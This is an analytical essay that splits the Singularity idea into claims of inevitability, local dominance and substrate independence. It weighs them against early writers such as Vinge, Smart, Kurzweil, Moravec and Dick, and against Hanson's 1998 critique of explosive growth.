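# Is intelligence the dominant trajectory of complex systems, whatever they are made of? An early Singularity claim and the evidence

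## The claim in three parts and what would test it

The technological Singularity is a supposed period in which greater-than-human intelligence makes change far faster, or far harder to foresee, than before. Most writing about it concerns machines that people might build. Around 2000, though, some of the writers who expected a Singularity saw computers as only the latest stage of a much older process. They held that complex systems tend to produce intelligence, that intelligence then becomes the main cause of what happens around it, and that this continues whatever the intelligence is made of. Other writers thought this overstated the role of intelligence, which they saw as one cause among many, effective only together with energy, tools, institutions, other minds and time.

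The idea of a runaway in intelligence is older. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined such a machine as one far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is such an activity, so this machine could design a better one. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later ones and called the result an "intelligence explosion". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted that passage in *Technological Singularity* and added, about prediction, that the Singularity is where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge drew an analogy with evolution, in which animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials faster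 still, Vinge argued, would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals.

Good and Vinge both start late in the story, with people already around to build the machine. The broader view has to cover what came before the people too, and it comes apart into three claims:

1. Given enough time and suitable conditions, complex systems will produce growing intelligence (the inevitability claim).
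2. Where intelligence appears, it becomes the main cause of what happens next in that region (the local dominance claim).
3. The growth of intelligence does not depend on any particular substrate, meaning the physical material in which a process runs, such as neurons or silicon chips (the substrate independence claim).

This is a composite. Smart (2001), in *What is the Singularity?*, described information-processing systems as "matter-independent", which is close to the substrate claim, and Kurzweil, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, called exponential growth a feature of any evolutionary process, which leans towards inevitability. A writer who asserts one part has not thereby asserted the others. (The word "inevitability" also has another use in this literature. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012) divides the debate into an explosion thesis,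 an unfriendliness thesis and an inevitability thesis. Whether intelligent systems would be friendly plays no part in the three claims above.)

Any of the three claims could be true without the other two. If every planet with long-lived oceans eventually produced an animal like an octopus and then a more intelligent one, but only nerve tissue could support intelligence and microbes still controlled the planet's chemistry, intelligence would be inevitable but unimportant. If one species in a galaxy became intelligent through a series of accidents unlikely to happen again, and rebuilt the surface of its planet using brains that no other material could replace, intelligence would be dominant on that planet but not inevitable. If minds could develop in almost any material but rarely did, and climate and fuel determined what happened to them, only the substrate claim would be true.

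The separation matters because one fact can be good evidence for one part and nearly worthless for another. The existence of humans is an example. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. He grants that an opponent could reply that evolution needed an enormous amount of luck. That reply does little damage to his argument, which only needs intelligence to be attainable, but it would defeat the claim that intelligence is inevitable.

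### What counts as intelligence

Intelligence here means the ability to model one's surroundings and choose actions that reach goals in many different situations. It is not the same as consciousness. Chalmers also sets consciousness aside and measures intelligence by behaviour alone because, he argues, systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

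Some researchers doubt that intelligence is a single thing that can be measured. Chalmers avoids this problem by dropping the word and talking about two capacities. The first is self-amplifying, meaning that whoever has more of it can build systems with even more. Programming ability might be an example. The second is whatever we care about, such as doing science or taking over the world. The argument works only if the two rise together. That could be true for some capacities we care about and not others, and Chalmers thinks it is more likely for doing science than for being happy.

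The local dominance claim can't be tested if "intelligent" just means "good at getting its way", because intelligence then dominates by definition. The definition therefore has to be about how well a system *chooses* among the actions available to it. A brilliant prisoner in a locked cell chooses well among very few actions. A key or a friend outside would make more actions available, and these have to count as separate causes.

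### What "main cause" can mean

The geneticist Richard Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, argued that causes often don't have separate shares of an effect. When they don't, "main cause" can't mean "the cause with the largest share". If two men each lay bricks, we can count the bricks to find how much of the wall each one built. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't work out each man's share by comparing the volumes of mortar and brick. The same is true of causes that interact. Lewontin was writing about genes and environment, and concluded that nobody can say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes.

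Scientists usually respond by asking what produced the *differences* in height across a population, rather than what produced one man's height. A statistical method called analysis of variance divides those differences among causes. Lewontin objected that the answer is local. It depends on which genes and environments are common in that population at that time, so it can change completely when the mix changes, even though genes and environments work exactly as they did before. He allowed an exception for cases where the effects add, meaning that a change in one cause makes the same difference whatever the level of the other. In those cases, the method does recover how the causes work. According to Bourrat, who is one of several dissenters, most philosophers of biology now side with Lewontin on heritability.

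BlueSci's *You Are Your Genes and Your Environment* credits the psychologist Donald Hebb with asking which contributes more to a rectangle's area, its length or its width. The question has no answer, because area is length times width, and if either is zero there is no area. But the differences in area among a group of rectangles can come mostly from one dimension, as Macmillan's textbook figure *A geometric analogy to heritability* shows.

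Four rectangles with lengths of 2 or 10 and widths of 4 or 5 have areas of 8, 10, 40 and 50. Increasing the length from 2 to 10 adds 32 or 40 to the area, depending on the width. Increasing the width from 4 to 5 adds 2 or 10, depending on the length. Analysis of variance attributes about 96 percent of the variation in area to length. If the two ranges were swapped, it would attribute about 96 percent to width, although area would still be length times width.

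If a rectangle's length and width can each range from 2 to 10, neither dominates the area, because changing whichever side is shorter has the larger effect. When the rectangle is 10 long and 2 wide, varying the width across its whole range takes the area from 20 to 100, while varying the length takes it only from 4 to 20. The reverse is true when the rectangle is 2 long and 10 wide.

The rival to local dominance is the entangled-cause view, which holds that intelligence has no fixed power because its effect depends on other causes. The rectangles show that this view is easier to establish than its holders might expect, but also that it settles less. In the first group, length has no fixed power either (it adds 32 in one case and 40 in the other), yet its effect is always larger than that of width. So showing that intelligence needs energy and tools does not refute local dominance. A critic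 would have to show that the cause with the largest effect changes with the circumstances, as it does in the second group. And an advocate who shows that intelligence explains most of the differences in some setting may only have found a setting where everything else was nearly constant.

### A test for local dominance

What remains is to compare differences directly. The philosopher Robert Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, defines the strength of a cause C for an effect E as

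E(C1 & W) − E(C0 & W)

where C1 is the actual level of the cause, C0 is some other level to compare it with, and W is the background, which stays the same in both terms. For local dominance this gives a procedure. Change intelligence alone, across the range it could realistically take in that kind of region, and record how far the outcome moves. Put intelligence back, and do the same for energy, then for tools, institutions, the number of other minds and the time available. Repeat the whole exercise against different realistic backgrounds. Intelligence dominates if it moves the outcome furthest against most of them.

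The result depends on which changes count as "realistic". Northcott gives the invented example of a farmer whose plots are divided equally among three fertilizers and three breeds of plant. Analysis of variance picks fertilizer as the stronger cause by a huge margin. But if the farmer can either raise the share of plots on the best fertilizer from a third to two fifths, which adds 3 units to the average height, or plant the best breed everywhere, which adds 5, then breed has the larger effect. If the options are instead to put half the plots on the best fertilizer or to use the best breed for two thirds of the plants, fertilizer has the larger effect, by 7.5 to 2.5. Someone who picks the ranges after seeing the results can therefore make intelligence look like the stronger or the weaker cause, so the ranges have to be set beforehand.

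The ranges being compared also have to exclude absurd values. *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* (Baron, Beebee and colleagues, 2025) discusses a forest fire that begins when lightning hits a tree. Oxygen ranks above lightning if causes are ranked by how necessary they were, because nothing burns without oxygen, while a careless smoker might have started the fire without lightning. Lightning ranks higher if causes are ranked by how close each came to being enough on its own. Comparing causes over realistic ranges mostly resolves the puzzle. Forests never lack oxygen, so oxygen barely varies and explains almost none of the difference between forests that burn and forests that don't. In the same way, "no intelligence at all" and "no energy at all" are poor baselines, because each wipes out nearly everything and the two come out about equal.

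Baron and colleagues deny that one cause of a particular event can be *more* of a cause than another. Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, argues the opposite. The test is compatible with both views because it concerns kinds of region rather than single events, and Baron and colleagues find it plausible that *types* of cause differ in strength. For example, smoking may be a stronger cause of heart disease than obesity in a given population. But a single history, however striking, is weak evidence about kinds of region.

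Northcott notes that changing a cause will also change the background a little, and sets this aside as a technical detail. For intelligence, this change is too important to set aside, because intelligent creatures make tools and find fuel, and that is a large part of what people mean when they call intelligence powerful. Holding the tools fixed while raising intelligence leaves this effect out of the test, but letting the tools improve means crediting intelligence with work that the tools did. The fair approach is to run the test both ways, and to do the same for the other causes, since a surplus of food or fuel can also support more thinking. A cause that ranks first only when its side effects are counted has a weaker claim to dominance than one that ranks first either way.

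### What "trajectory" can mean

People who call intelligence the trajectory of complex systems may have any of several things in mind, and Vinge used at least three of them in a few pages. One is an observed trend: computer hardware had improved along an "amazingly steady curve" for decades, and Vinge extended it. A trend by itself is a record of the past and gives no reason for the curve to go on. (Nor does it show a push in any direction, since a spread away from a lower limit can look like a climb.)

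Vinge also proposed a mechanism, competition. He argued that every advance in automation gives such an advantage in business, war and even art that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first. This is a tendency, and unlike a bare trend, it predicts that progress should slow where competition is absent.

The strongest sense is an end state that many starting points lead to. Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers, large networks, close links between people and machines, and improved human biology. If all four lead to the same result, blocking one changes little except the date. But Vinge said that three of them depend on better hardware, so the routes are less independent than they may seem. To its credit, the essay also named a sign of failure in advance: hardware performance that levels off in the early 2000s because nobody can automate the design work.

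### What would count for and against each part

The best support for the inevitability claim would be intelligence arising repeatedly, in different bodies and habitats, in lineages that separated long before any of them had much of it. Long periods in which conditions were suitable but intelligence didn't arise would count against the claim. This test requires a definition of "suitable" that doesn't depend on whether intelligence arose. Chalmers faced the same problem when he predicted superintelligence "absent defeaters", an exception that covers events such as nuclear war. If he had counted anything that prevents a singularity as a defeater, his prediction would have been close to trivial.

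The claim of local dominance would be stronger if pairs of regions that match in energy, tools and institutions but differ in intelligence later diverged far more than pairs that match in intelligence but differ in the other three. It would be weaker if large increases in intelligence repeatedly had little effect on outcomes until some other input also increased.

The substrate claim would gain support if intelligence kept growing after the process moved from one material to a very different one. An ability that could be achieved in only one material, however much effort went into the others, would count against it. A slowdown within a single material would be little or no evidence against the claim, because growth could continue in another. This makes the claim hard to refute quickly, so its defenders should say how long a stall would count against it.

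## How early Singularity writers argued for it

Growth in intelligence might level off, just as rabbits that reach a new country multiply only until food and space run short. Around 2000, most people who expected a Singularity answered this objection in a similar way. They argued that when growth stops in one material or method, it carries on in the next.

### Changing materials to escape limits

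The most sweeping version came from John Smart, who, according to Edge's *John Smart*, started the website SingularityWatch.com in 1999 to explore accelerating change. Smart comes closer than the other writers of the period to holding all three parts of the claim. In his 2001 essay, Smart agreed that biological populations follow S-shaped curves, and he expected the shrinking of chip components to reach a physical limit around 2010. He thought neither fact mattered. His argument runs roughly like this:

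1. Every material limits how much information processing it can support.
2. Throughout the known history of the universe, information processing has moved to new arrangements that need less space, energy and matter.
3. So the limits of any one material don't limit information processing itself, which is "matter-independent".

To support the second step, Smart listed five stages on Earth, in order: atoms and molecules, genes in cells, neurons, ideas passing between minds, and technology outside the brain. He wrote that each stage needs less space, matter, energy and time for a given computation than the one before. Digital computers had repeated the pattern within a century, going from mechanical parts to electromechanical ones, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

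Smart's argument contains all three parts of the claim. He wrote that new forms "always" process information exponentially faster (inevitability), that information controls how matter and energy reorganize (close to local dominance), and that no material is essential (substrate independence). But his subject was information processing, which is broader than intelligence. He used "computation" to mean forming an encoded representation of the outside world inside a system. This includes modelling one's surroundings but not choosing actions, and it is hard to see how an atom does either. The early stages on his list are therefore weak evidence about intelligence.

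It is also a large step from "always so far" to "free of limits". Someone who has changed jobs four times, each time for more money, has some reason to expect another raise, but no reason to think that salaries have no ceiling. Smart's five stages likewise contain only four changes. All four happened on our own planet, and nobody would have been here to write about them if one of the early changes had failed.

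In an online discussion, *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (Vinge and Kurzweil, 2002), Vinge said that the apparent inevitability of good outcomes in history might be "blind luck", which looks like a rule only to those who survived. The same could be true of a tendency towards intelligence.

Kurzweil gave a narrower version of Smart's reply. He conceded that every method of computing follows an S-curve, but pointed out that computing had already changed methods at least four times. He predicted that transistors would stop shrinking by 2019 and expected three-dimensional circuits to take over. Unlike Smart, Kurzweil accepted a final limit, set by how much intelligence matter and energy can support. He expected it to become an issue within a couple of centuries.

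In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) described one such rescue in more detail. He wrote that experienced engineers in the mid-1970s warned that chips could not improve much further. The finest details were approaching 3 micrometres, barely more than the wavelength of the light used to make them. Heat was building up, and radiation was corrupting the smaller memory cells. Manufacturers then switched to shorter wavelengths, lowered voltages and found better insulators and non-radioactive packaging, and progress sped up. Many of the fixes had existed in research labs for years, and companies spent heavily on them once the need was acute. Moravec wrote, "Where there is sufficient financial incentive, there is a way."

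This is a better reason to expect more growth than a list of past stages, because it explains why the change happened. But it also makes growth depend on demand from a rich industry, which is what kept chips improving. No such industry existed when animals first evolved neurons, so something else must have driven that change.

### Each stage as a tool for the next

Kurzweil argued that evolution speeds up, in neurons and chips alike, because each stage provides more powerful tools for the next. In his account, DNA kept a record of what had worked, so later experiments could build on it. The Cambrian explosion settled the basic body plans of animals, after which organs such as the brain could evolve faster. When a species with both reason and an opposable thumb appeared, the leading edge of evolution passed from genes to technology. In a 2001 talk for Edge, Kurzweil added the example of computer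 designers, who once drew their machines with pen and paper but by then had software that let them create a very complex system in a couple of days.

On this account, technology is a continuation of biological evolution and follows the same law. That is why Kurzweil thought the rabbits were a bad comparison. Rabbits run out of food, but an evolutionary process runs on its own accumulated order and on the variety that a changing environment supplies, and he considered both "relatively unbounded". (He also put the argument into equations, whose results depend heavily on how much each gain in knowledge adds to computing power.)

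But rabbits have positive feedback as well. More rabbits produce more rabbits, which is why the middle of an S-curve is steep. Feedback explains why growth speeds up while conditions allow it, but not how long they will. It also produces acceleration only if the next improvement isn't too much harder than the last. If designers' tools become twice as good while the next chip becomes twice as hard to design, the pace stays the same. Kurzweil's list of resources also leaves out some that matter a lot for computers, including money, even though he wrote that growing spending on computation was a second source of its growth.

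Moravec gave a similar account but paid more attention to why each stage is faster. *After Life* (Moravec 1989), an article adapted from his book *Mind Children* (1988), begins with genetic evolution. Animals then evolve nervous systems that can learn, which is faster because an animal can try something new without growing a new body. Some animals pass on what they learn, by example and later through language. Foresight lets them consider an action without taking it. Finally, people build machines that process information. Moravec compared the machines of 1900 to bacteria and those of the late 1980s to insects, and said that this progress "invites extrapolation" to machines that match human minds and then design cleverer successors.

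"Invites" fits a trend that has a plausible mechanism but no guarantee. Moravec plainly held the substrate claim, since his successors to humanity are machines. It is less clear whether he held the other two parts. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he noted that intelligence had evolved separately in molluscs and vertebrates, but he used this to argue that engineers could build it, which doesn't require every planet to produce it. He also called human culture the most potent force on the Earth's surface, while allowing that humans may not be the most intelligent animals individually. That view attributes human influence to what people accumulate and share, and only indirectly to individual intelligence.

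Moravec's forecasts can be checked against events. In 1978 he estimated that computers were about a million times less powerful than the human nervous system and thought that engineers could close the gap in ten years. Eleven years later, he estimated that the brain was still 10,000 times as powerful as the fastest commercial supercomputer. In 1998 he raised his estimate of the brain's power tenfold, to 100 trillion instructions per second, and predicted cheap machines of that power for the 2020s, which has held up far better. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of that power, but he didn't expect anyone to use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate a person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans" were available. So even Moravec based his date for the arrival of machine successors partly on cost, choosing the time when a machine brain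 would cost about $1,000.

In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) put more weight on hardware alone, writing that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power". The economist Robin Hanson asked him what this meant. If progress depended on the speed of the typical researcher's computer, Hanson suggested, a funder could speed it up greatly by firing most of the researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. In the same exchange, Hanson and Moravec (1998), Moravec said that human intuition requires terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as fast processing.

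### Development instead of accident

By 2003 Smart was claiming that some change is predictable, which is a stronger claim than a trend. On 20 May that year he spoke to about thirty people at a Stanford student residence, and a listener, Peter Chou, published notes on the talk. The notes are compressed, and Chou filled some gaps from Smart's website. *Understanding the Singularity* (Chou, 2003) reports that Smart divided change into evolution, which is random and contingent, and development, which is predictable both in its path and in its cycle of growth, maturity, replication and senescence. His example was the thumbprints of twins, presumably because identical twins develop the same body plan but end up with different prints.

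Smart classed the growth of computation as development. In what he called MEST compression, each new stage uses less space, time, energy and matter per computation. He held that computation is the only thing in the universe that doesn't slow down. Other growing systems saturate, he said, because they use up the resources in their niche or meet competitors of similar complexity. He suggested that computation avoids both limits because it needs fewer and fewer resources and because a more complex system has no rivals at its own level.

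Needing less per computation isn't the same as having no limit. If the supply of energy is fixed, computation can grow for ever only if its cost can approach zero. Smart cited the physicist Rolf Landauer for the absence of any minimum, and Kurzweil told the 2002 chat that the physicist Edward Fredkin had shown there was no lower bound. (Landauer is better known for finding a minimum, the energy that a computer must spend to erase one bit. A machine that erased nothing could avoid that cost in principle.)

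The comparison with an embryo causes more difficulty. Biologists know that embryos develop predictably because they have watched a great many of them, and nobody has watched a second Earth. Smart therefore needed a way to tell, from a single history, which events belonged to a developmental path and which were accidents. He seems to have known this. Among his closing questions to the audience were how to distinguish the two, and what to measure to find out whether global computing is on an S-curve or on a J-curve, which keeps climbing. Those are the right questions, but until somebody answers them, calling the growth of intelligence "development" assumes what Smart had to show. Organisms also stop growing, and his own cycle ends in senescence. (Smart did have a speculative sequel, in which intelligence ends up in black holes that may produce new universes, an idea he later worked into his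 transcension hypothesis.)

Another weakness of Smart's timetable is that its date for the Singularity follows from where he drew the boundaries between eras. He divided the years from 1390 onwards into eras lasting 110, 100, 90 years and so on down to 10, and arrived at a Singularity around 2060. Eras that each last ten years less than the one before have to run out, whatever happens in them. In 2003, the most recent boundary he could compare with events was 1990.

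A more modest example in the talk is better evidence. In 1977 the chemist Richard Dickerson fitted a formula to the number of proteins whose three-dimensional structures were known, which was then 23. The formula predicted 12,066 by late March 2001, and the actual count was 12,123. So some trends do continue steadily for decades. But a speaker in 2003 would choose this formula over others because it had worked.

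### Intelligence as the driving force

Steven Dick, a historian of astronomy, argued directly that intelligence drives cultural change more than anything else does. Dick (2003), in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, proposed that we may live in a "postbiological" universe, one where most intelligence has become artificial. He had three premises:

- Intelligence elsewhere could be billions of years old. (Dick's range was 1.7 to 8 billion.)
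- A technological civilization lasts more than 100 years, and probably much longer.
- In the long run, cultural evolution overtakes biological evolution and produces something far beyond biological intelligence.

Astronomy supports the premise about age. The only evidence about how long civilizations last comes from our own, which had used radio for about a century. The argument depends most on the premise about culture, but Dick acknowledged that no widely accepted theory of cultural evolution existed. He could only extrapolate current trends and draw on some very general ideas about evolution.

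Dick based his prediction on these trends and what he called the Intelligence Principle. Under this principle, what drives cultural evolution most is the effort to preserve, improve and pass on what people know and how well they think, and "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved." He concluded that a civilization more than 1,000 years into its computer age would almost certainly be postbiological. If biological civilizations last a few thousand years and their successors a billion, only about one civilization in a million is still biological. He quoted Moravec's prediction in *Mind Children* of a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

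Dick defended the principle by appeal to competition. He argued that knowledge gives people, groups and societies an advantage, that larger brains helped *Homo sapiens* to outcompete other hominids, and that a society that could raise its intelligence but didn't would be taking a risk. He applied the local dominance claim to culture, accepting that other forces may also drive it but ranking intelligence as the strongest and most basic of them. He also accepted the substrate claim, because he thought civilizations have plenty of time to build thinking machines. His reasoning starts with civilizations that already exist, so he did not argue that intelligence was inevitable from the beginning.

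One of Dick's own facts counts against the principle. He said that the size and structure of the human brain, which he linked to intelligence at the level of the species, had not changed in 100,000 years, yet human culture changed enormously in that time. A capacity that stayed the same can't explain the difference between a camp of hunters and a city, although it may have been necessary for both. Dick could answer that the principle covers knowledge as well as intelligence, and knowledge did grow. But then writing, schools, trade and larger populations explain much of the change, and supporters of the rival view want to count these as separate causes.

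Dick's answer to objections is also circular. He mentioned that Moravec and Kurzweil might underestimate moral resistance, and that the political scientist Francis Fukuyama wanted to regulate biotechnology to preserve human nature. He replied that such objections may matter less over time "as the Intelligence Principle asserts itself". But the principle is supposed to settle whether a society could decide *not* to improve its intelligence, so he can't assume it in answering them. His argument from competition is stronger, though like Vinge's it depends on the existence of rivals, and it would weaken if they could enforce an agreement.

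Kurzweil was blunter in the 2002 chat. A participant asked whether evolution would go on favouring intelligence or would start to prefer stronger bodies, and he answered: "Intelligence will always win out." It would be clever enough, he said, to get around lesser distinctions. This works for obstacles that cleverness can get around, and Kurzweil named one that it might not. He called an unstoppable engineered pathogen a grave danger, and a pathogen has no intelligence at all. (He also remarked that bacteria were doing well and made up more of the planet's living mass than humans.)

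Kurzweil and Dick both thought intelligence was powerful, but they disagreed about whether older intelligences could exist without our noticing. Dick thought that the first intelligence could have appeared 7.5 billion years ago, and that old machine civilizations might have little interest in signalling to us. Kurzweil thought that any earlier superintelligence would by now have turned the universe into "smart matter". Since nobody sees this, he believed that humans came first. His view allows intelligence to dominate once it appears, but makes it harder to argue that intelligence is inevitable. If complex systems reliably produce intelligence, it is odd that so many other planets have had so much time and produced none. Kurzweil granted that being first "may seem unlikely", but replied that the existence of a universe so well suited to evolving matter is unlikely too.

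### Doubts among believers

Kurzweil was most certain that nothing would stop technological progress. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), he said that two world wars and the Cold War had not made "the slightest dent" in the underlying trends, and that the Great Depression was a small deviation from which the economy quickly recovered. He called halting the process "essentially impossible". In the Edge talk, he compared ethical debates to stones in a stream, which the water runs around. The future he described would arrive through thousands of small steps, each just a company's next product, and a company that refused to take its step would go out of business.

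Wars are a poor test of this, because a trend that continues while governments are pouring money into it might not continue without the money. Gardner Dozois, the science fiction editor who hosted the 2002 chat, pointed out that the Second World War had sped technology up, and Moravec traced an acceleration in computing to the electronic machines that appeared during the war. The Depression is a better test, because money was short. If the economy did return to its old path, that is Kurzweil's best evidence on this point, but it shows only that the trend can survive a bad decade. Kurzweil accepted that a "total disaster" could end it.

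Max More, the philosopher on the other side of that dialogue, expected a Singularity around the middle of the century but wrote, "I do not see it as inevitable." He thought it would take hard work, some wisdom and some luck. More had worked with businesses and had seen that projects to install good customer-management software often failed because managers planned them badly and left procedures and incentives as they were. Companies had used computers for decades before productivity rose in the mid-1990s. He argued that the slower parts of technology and society would hold back the faster ones, though he couldn't say by how much (perhaps two years, perhaps twenty). Kurzweil replied that people were adopting new technologies faster too. More held this entangled-cause view even though he wanted the Singularity to happen.

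Vinge had gone further in September 1998, when Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated his ideas on the Extropians email list. He called betting on the outcome "really foolish" but ranked the scenarios. He thought the most likely was a very sudden takeoff from a network of many small devices. "No Singularity" came second, ahead of the use of computers to amplify human intelligence and the gradual merging of people and machines into a kind of global organism. His reason was that people might never get beyond existing software engineering and might fail to manage complexity. Faster chips don't automatically improve people's ability to organize complicated programs, which he saw as the bottleneck. In the same message, Vinge described superhuman intelligence as "a plausible eventuality" if technical progress continued for some time. Because this forecast is conditional, he shouldn't count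 as a supporter of the inevitability claim.

In *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* (2002), Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected instead that Kurzweil's inevitability left nothing for anyone to do. If someone said that a project would make a good outcome more likely, Yudkowsky argued, Kurzweil would treat this as an objection and argue against it, because it implies that without the project the outcome might be worse or might not come at all.

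The objection isn't logically decisive. It could be certain that somebody will build a technology while who builds it, and how carefully, remains open. Kurzweil did tell More that technology could go profoundly wrong and that people should keep their eye "on the ethical ball". But Yudkowsky also noticed that Kurzweil expected machines with human-level intelligence by 2029, yet put the Singularity in the 2040s. When Yudkowsky once asked him why minds running a million times faster wouldn't speed technology up, Kurzweil (by Yudkowsky's account) said this was another reason to expect Moore's law to stay on course. In that picture, intelligence results from the trend but barely affects it, which is nearly the opposite of local dominance. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil gives intelligence a larger role, imagining a thousand enhanced scientists who use technology to make themselves even more intelligent.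 He doesn't seem to have decided whether intelligence drives the trend or is merely one of its results.

### Recent versions

The newer arguments depend less on curves and more on biology. In his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas treats AI as the latest "major evolutionary transition", a term the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry used for events such as the origin of complex cells. In such a transition, formerly independent units come to reproduce only as a whole, they divide the labour, and new ways of storing and transmitting information appear. Agüera y Arcas reports the same three features in experiments with self-replicating programs. In the chapter *Evolutionary Transition*, he argues that transitions have become more frequent, because better predictors are also better learners and so reach the next transition sooner.

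This is Kurzweil's feedback again, with a more specific mechanism, but the way it counts transitions is a problem. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's 1995 list had eight transitions and ended with human language. Agüera y Arcas adds farming, cities, the Industrial Revolution and AI, and treats electrification as a further layer of the same kind. These additions all fall within roughly the last ten thousand years, and adding mainly recent events to a list makes events appear to speed up. He defends the additions by arguing that city dwellers depend on one another so completely that they could not survive alone, just as a cell could not survive outside its body. The argument is serious, but a biologist who requires a new unit to reproduce as a whole could fairly reject the additions, which would remove most of the recent acceleration.

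He is much more cautious about local dominance than Kurzweil or Dick. He credits coal with much of the Industrial Revolution and describes it as, in effect, producing the workers. He notes that older forms usually stay: complex cells didn't replace bacteria, and social insects didn't replace solitary ones. Each new dependence is also a weakness. He writes that a weapon that destroyed electronics across the United States would have been survivable in 1924 but would cause mass death a century later. He holds firmly to the substrate claim, since he regards AI as intelligent and as a manifestation of the same process as life. But he doesn't expect a sudden threshold. He thinks AI is already general and humanity is already collectively superintelligent.

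Smart still defends the strong version. In a recent interview, summarized in Daniel Faggella's notes to his podcast episode *John Smart*, he argues that intelligence passes through "constrained developmental stages", from chemistry to biology to nervous systems to digital cognition. He now compares artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) to the emergence of cells or brains, and calls it a "meta-system transition". That idea goes back to the cyberneticist Valentin Turchin in the 1970s, and Agüera y Arcas also draws on it. Apart from the term, Smart's position is close to the one he presented at Stanford, and the question he asked there, how to tell a developmental path from a series of accidents, still needs an answer.

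## How critics of the time placed intelligence among other causes

The economist Robin Hanson thought conversations about the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly. In 1998, as he explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he asked 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians email list.

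Most of the thirteen critics took machine intelligence seriously. Vinge remarked in his reply that people usually doubted that a machine could match a human mind at all, but these critics mostly attacked his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. Their comments are a good place to look for objections to local dominance, because the critics generally assumed that great intelligence would appear and argued about what it could do. Some doubted only that it would change the world quickly, while others denied that it would become the main cause of events.

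### Doubts about speed

Hanson's own comment disputed the idea that smart minds build smarter ones ever faster, because people tend to make the easiest improvements first. He thought people were picturing an engineer whose job is to repeatedly make himself 1 percent smarter. Each success makes him quicker at the next round, so if every round is equally hard, his intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time. But schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and the value of further schooling eventually falls. Factory workers also get more productive with practice, but more and more slowly.

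Hanson also cited evidence from the 20th century. Average IQ scores had risen a great deal (the Flynn effect), but steadily, without the acceleration that the simple theory predicts. For decades, computers had also made engineers far more capable without speeding up Moore's law. Hanson attributed this to the design work becoming harder as the engineers became better at it.

This steady pace is good evidence against an explosion, but weaker evidence about how much intelligence matters. If each new chip was harder to design than the last, the pace may have depended on engineers' growing ability, and without better tools they might have fallen behind. To measure the effect of intelligence, we would have to compare these engineers with others whose ability had stayed the same.

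Hanson reasoned similarly about the whole economy. Suppose smarter or faster minds make some kinds of work cheaper. World output jumps once and then grows at its old rate. An economy of 100 that grows by 3 percent a year might jump to 120, but a year later it would be at 123.6, which is still growth of 3 percent. He granted that bigger economies may grow faster. But that effect would have been at work for millennia, so it gave no reason to expect more than the acceleration already visible in history. (He did not rule out a change of pace. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), he suggested that the economy might switch to a much faster mode of growth in about a century and a half.)

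On speed, Vinge mostly repeated his analogy with evolution, in which faster simulation brings faster progress. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, took this to mean that progress speeds up when the processors doing the thinking run faster, and raised two objections. Growth rates had risen enormously over the last hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, even though brains ran at the same speed. Computers then became vastly faster, but growth hardly sped up.

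Hal Finney, a software developer, defended Vinge on both points. Finney wrote that many things affect progress, so past changes in progress don't show that fast computers would make no difference. Computers could also run larger and more detailed simulations than any mind, and there was probably a threshold below which they had little effect. Finney gave some idea of where that threshold might be, which matters because an unspecified threshold could explain any lack of results. On the trends of the time, the world's computers would have more total computing power than all human brains within a few decades. If they also had problem-solving methods as good as ours, he thought, the world's ability to solve problems might grow in proportion to its computing power.

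Hanson replied that even this might give an economy that doubled every two years, and he wasn't sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. It would still be astonishing, since an economy growing by 4 percent a year takes about 18 years to double. Finney had also suggested that laboratories might produce ideas far faster than society could absorb them. Hanson answered that people had always had more ideas than they could carry out, and that the rate at which they could absorb change had long been one of the limits on growth.

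Hanson thought Yudkowsky had made the closest thing to a coherent case for an explosion. Suppose that researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and that computers as capable as people then take over the research. The first doubling takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, so their speed would become infinite within four years. Hanson objected that the pace of improvement had never followed the amount of thought available in this way. The human population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in how long computers took to double in power. He added that no one would expect to halve that time by hiring twice as many researchers next year.

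Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the scenario only to illustrate positive feedback, and that it left out improvements in the *quality* of thought. Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen, pointed out that the feedback had already started. Engineers used each generation of chips to design the next, and he doubted that they could have built the current chips without the earlier ones, at least not in two years. Yet the result was steady doubling, and he saw no reason the next step should be explosive. His example shows that feedback doesn't guarantee an explosion, but people were still the slow part of that loop, so it doesn't show what would happen without them.

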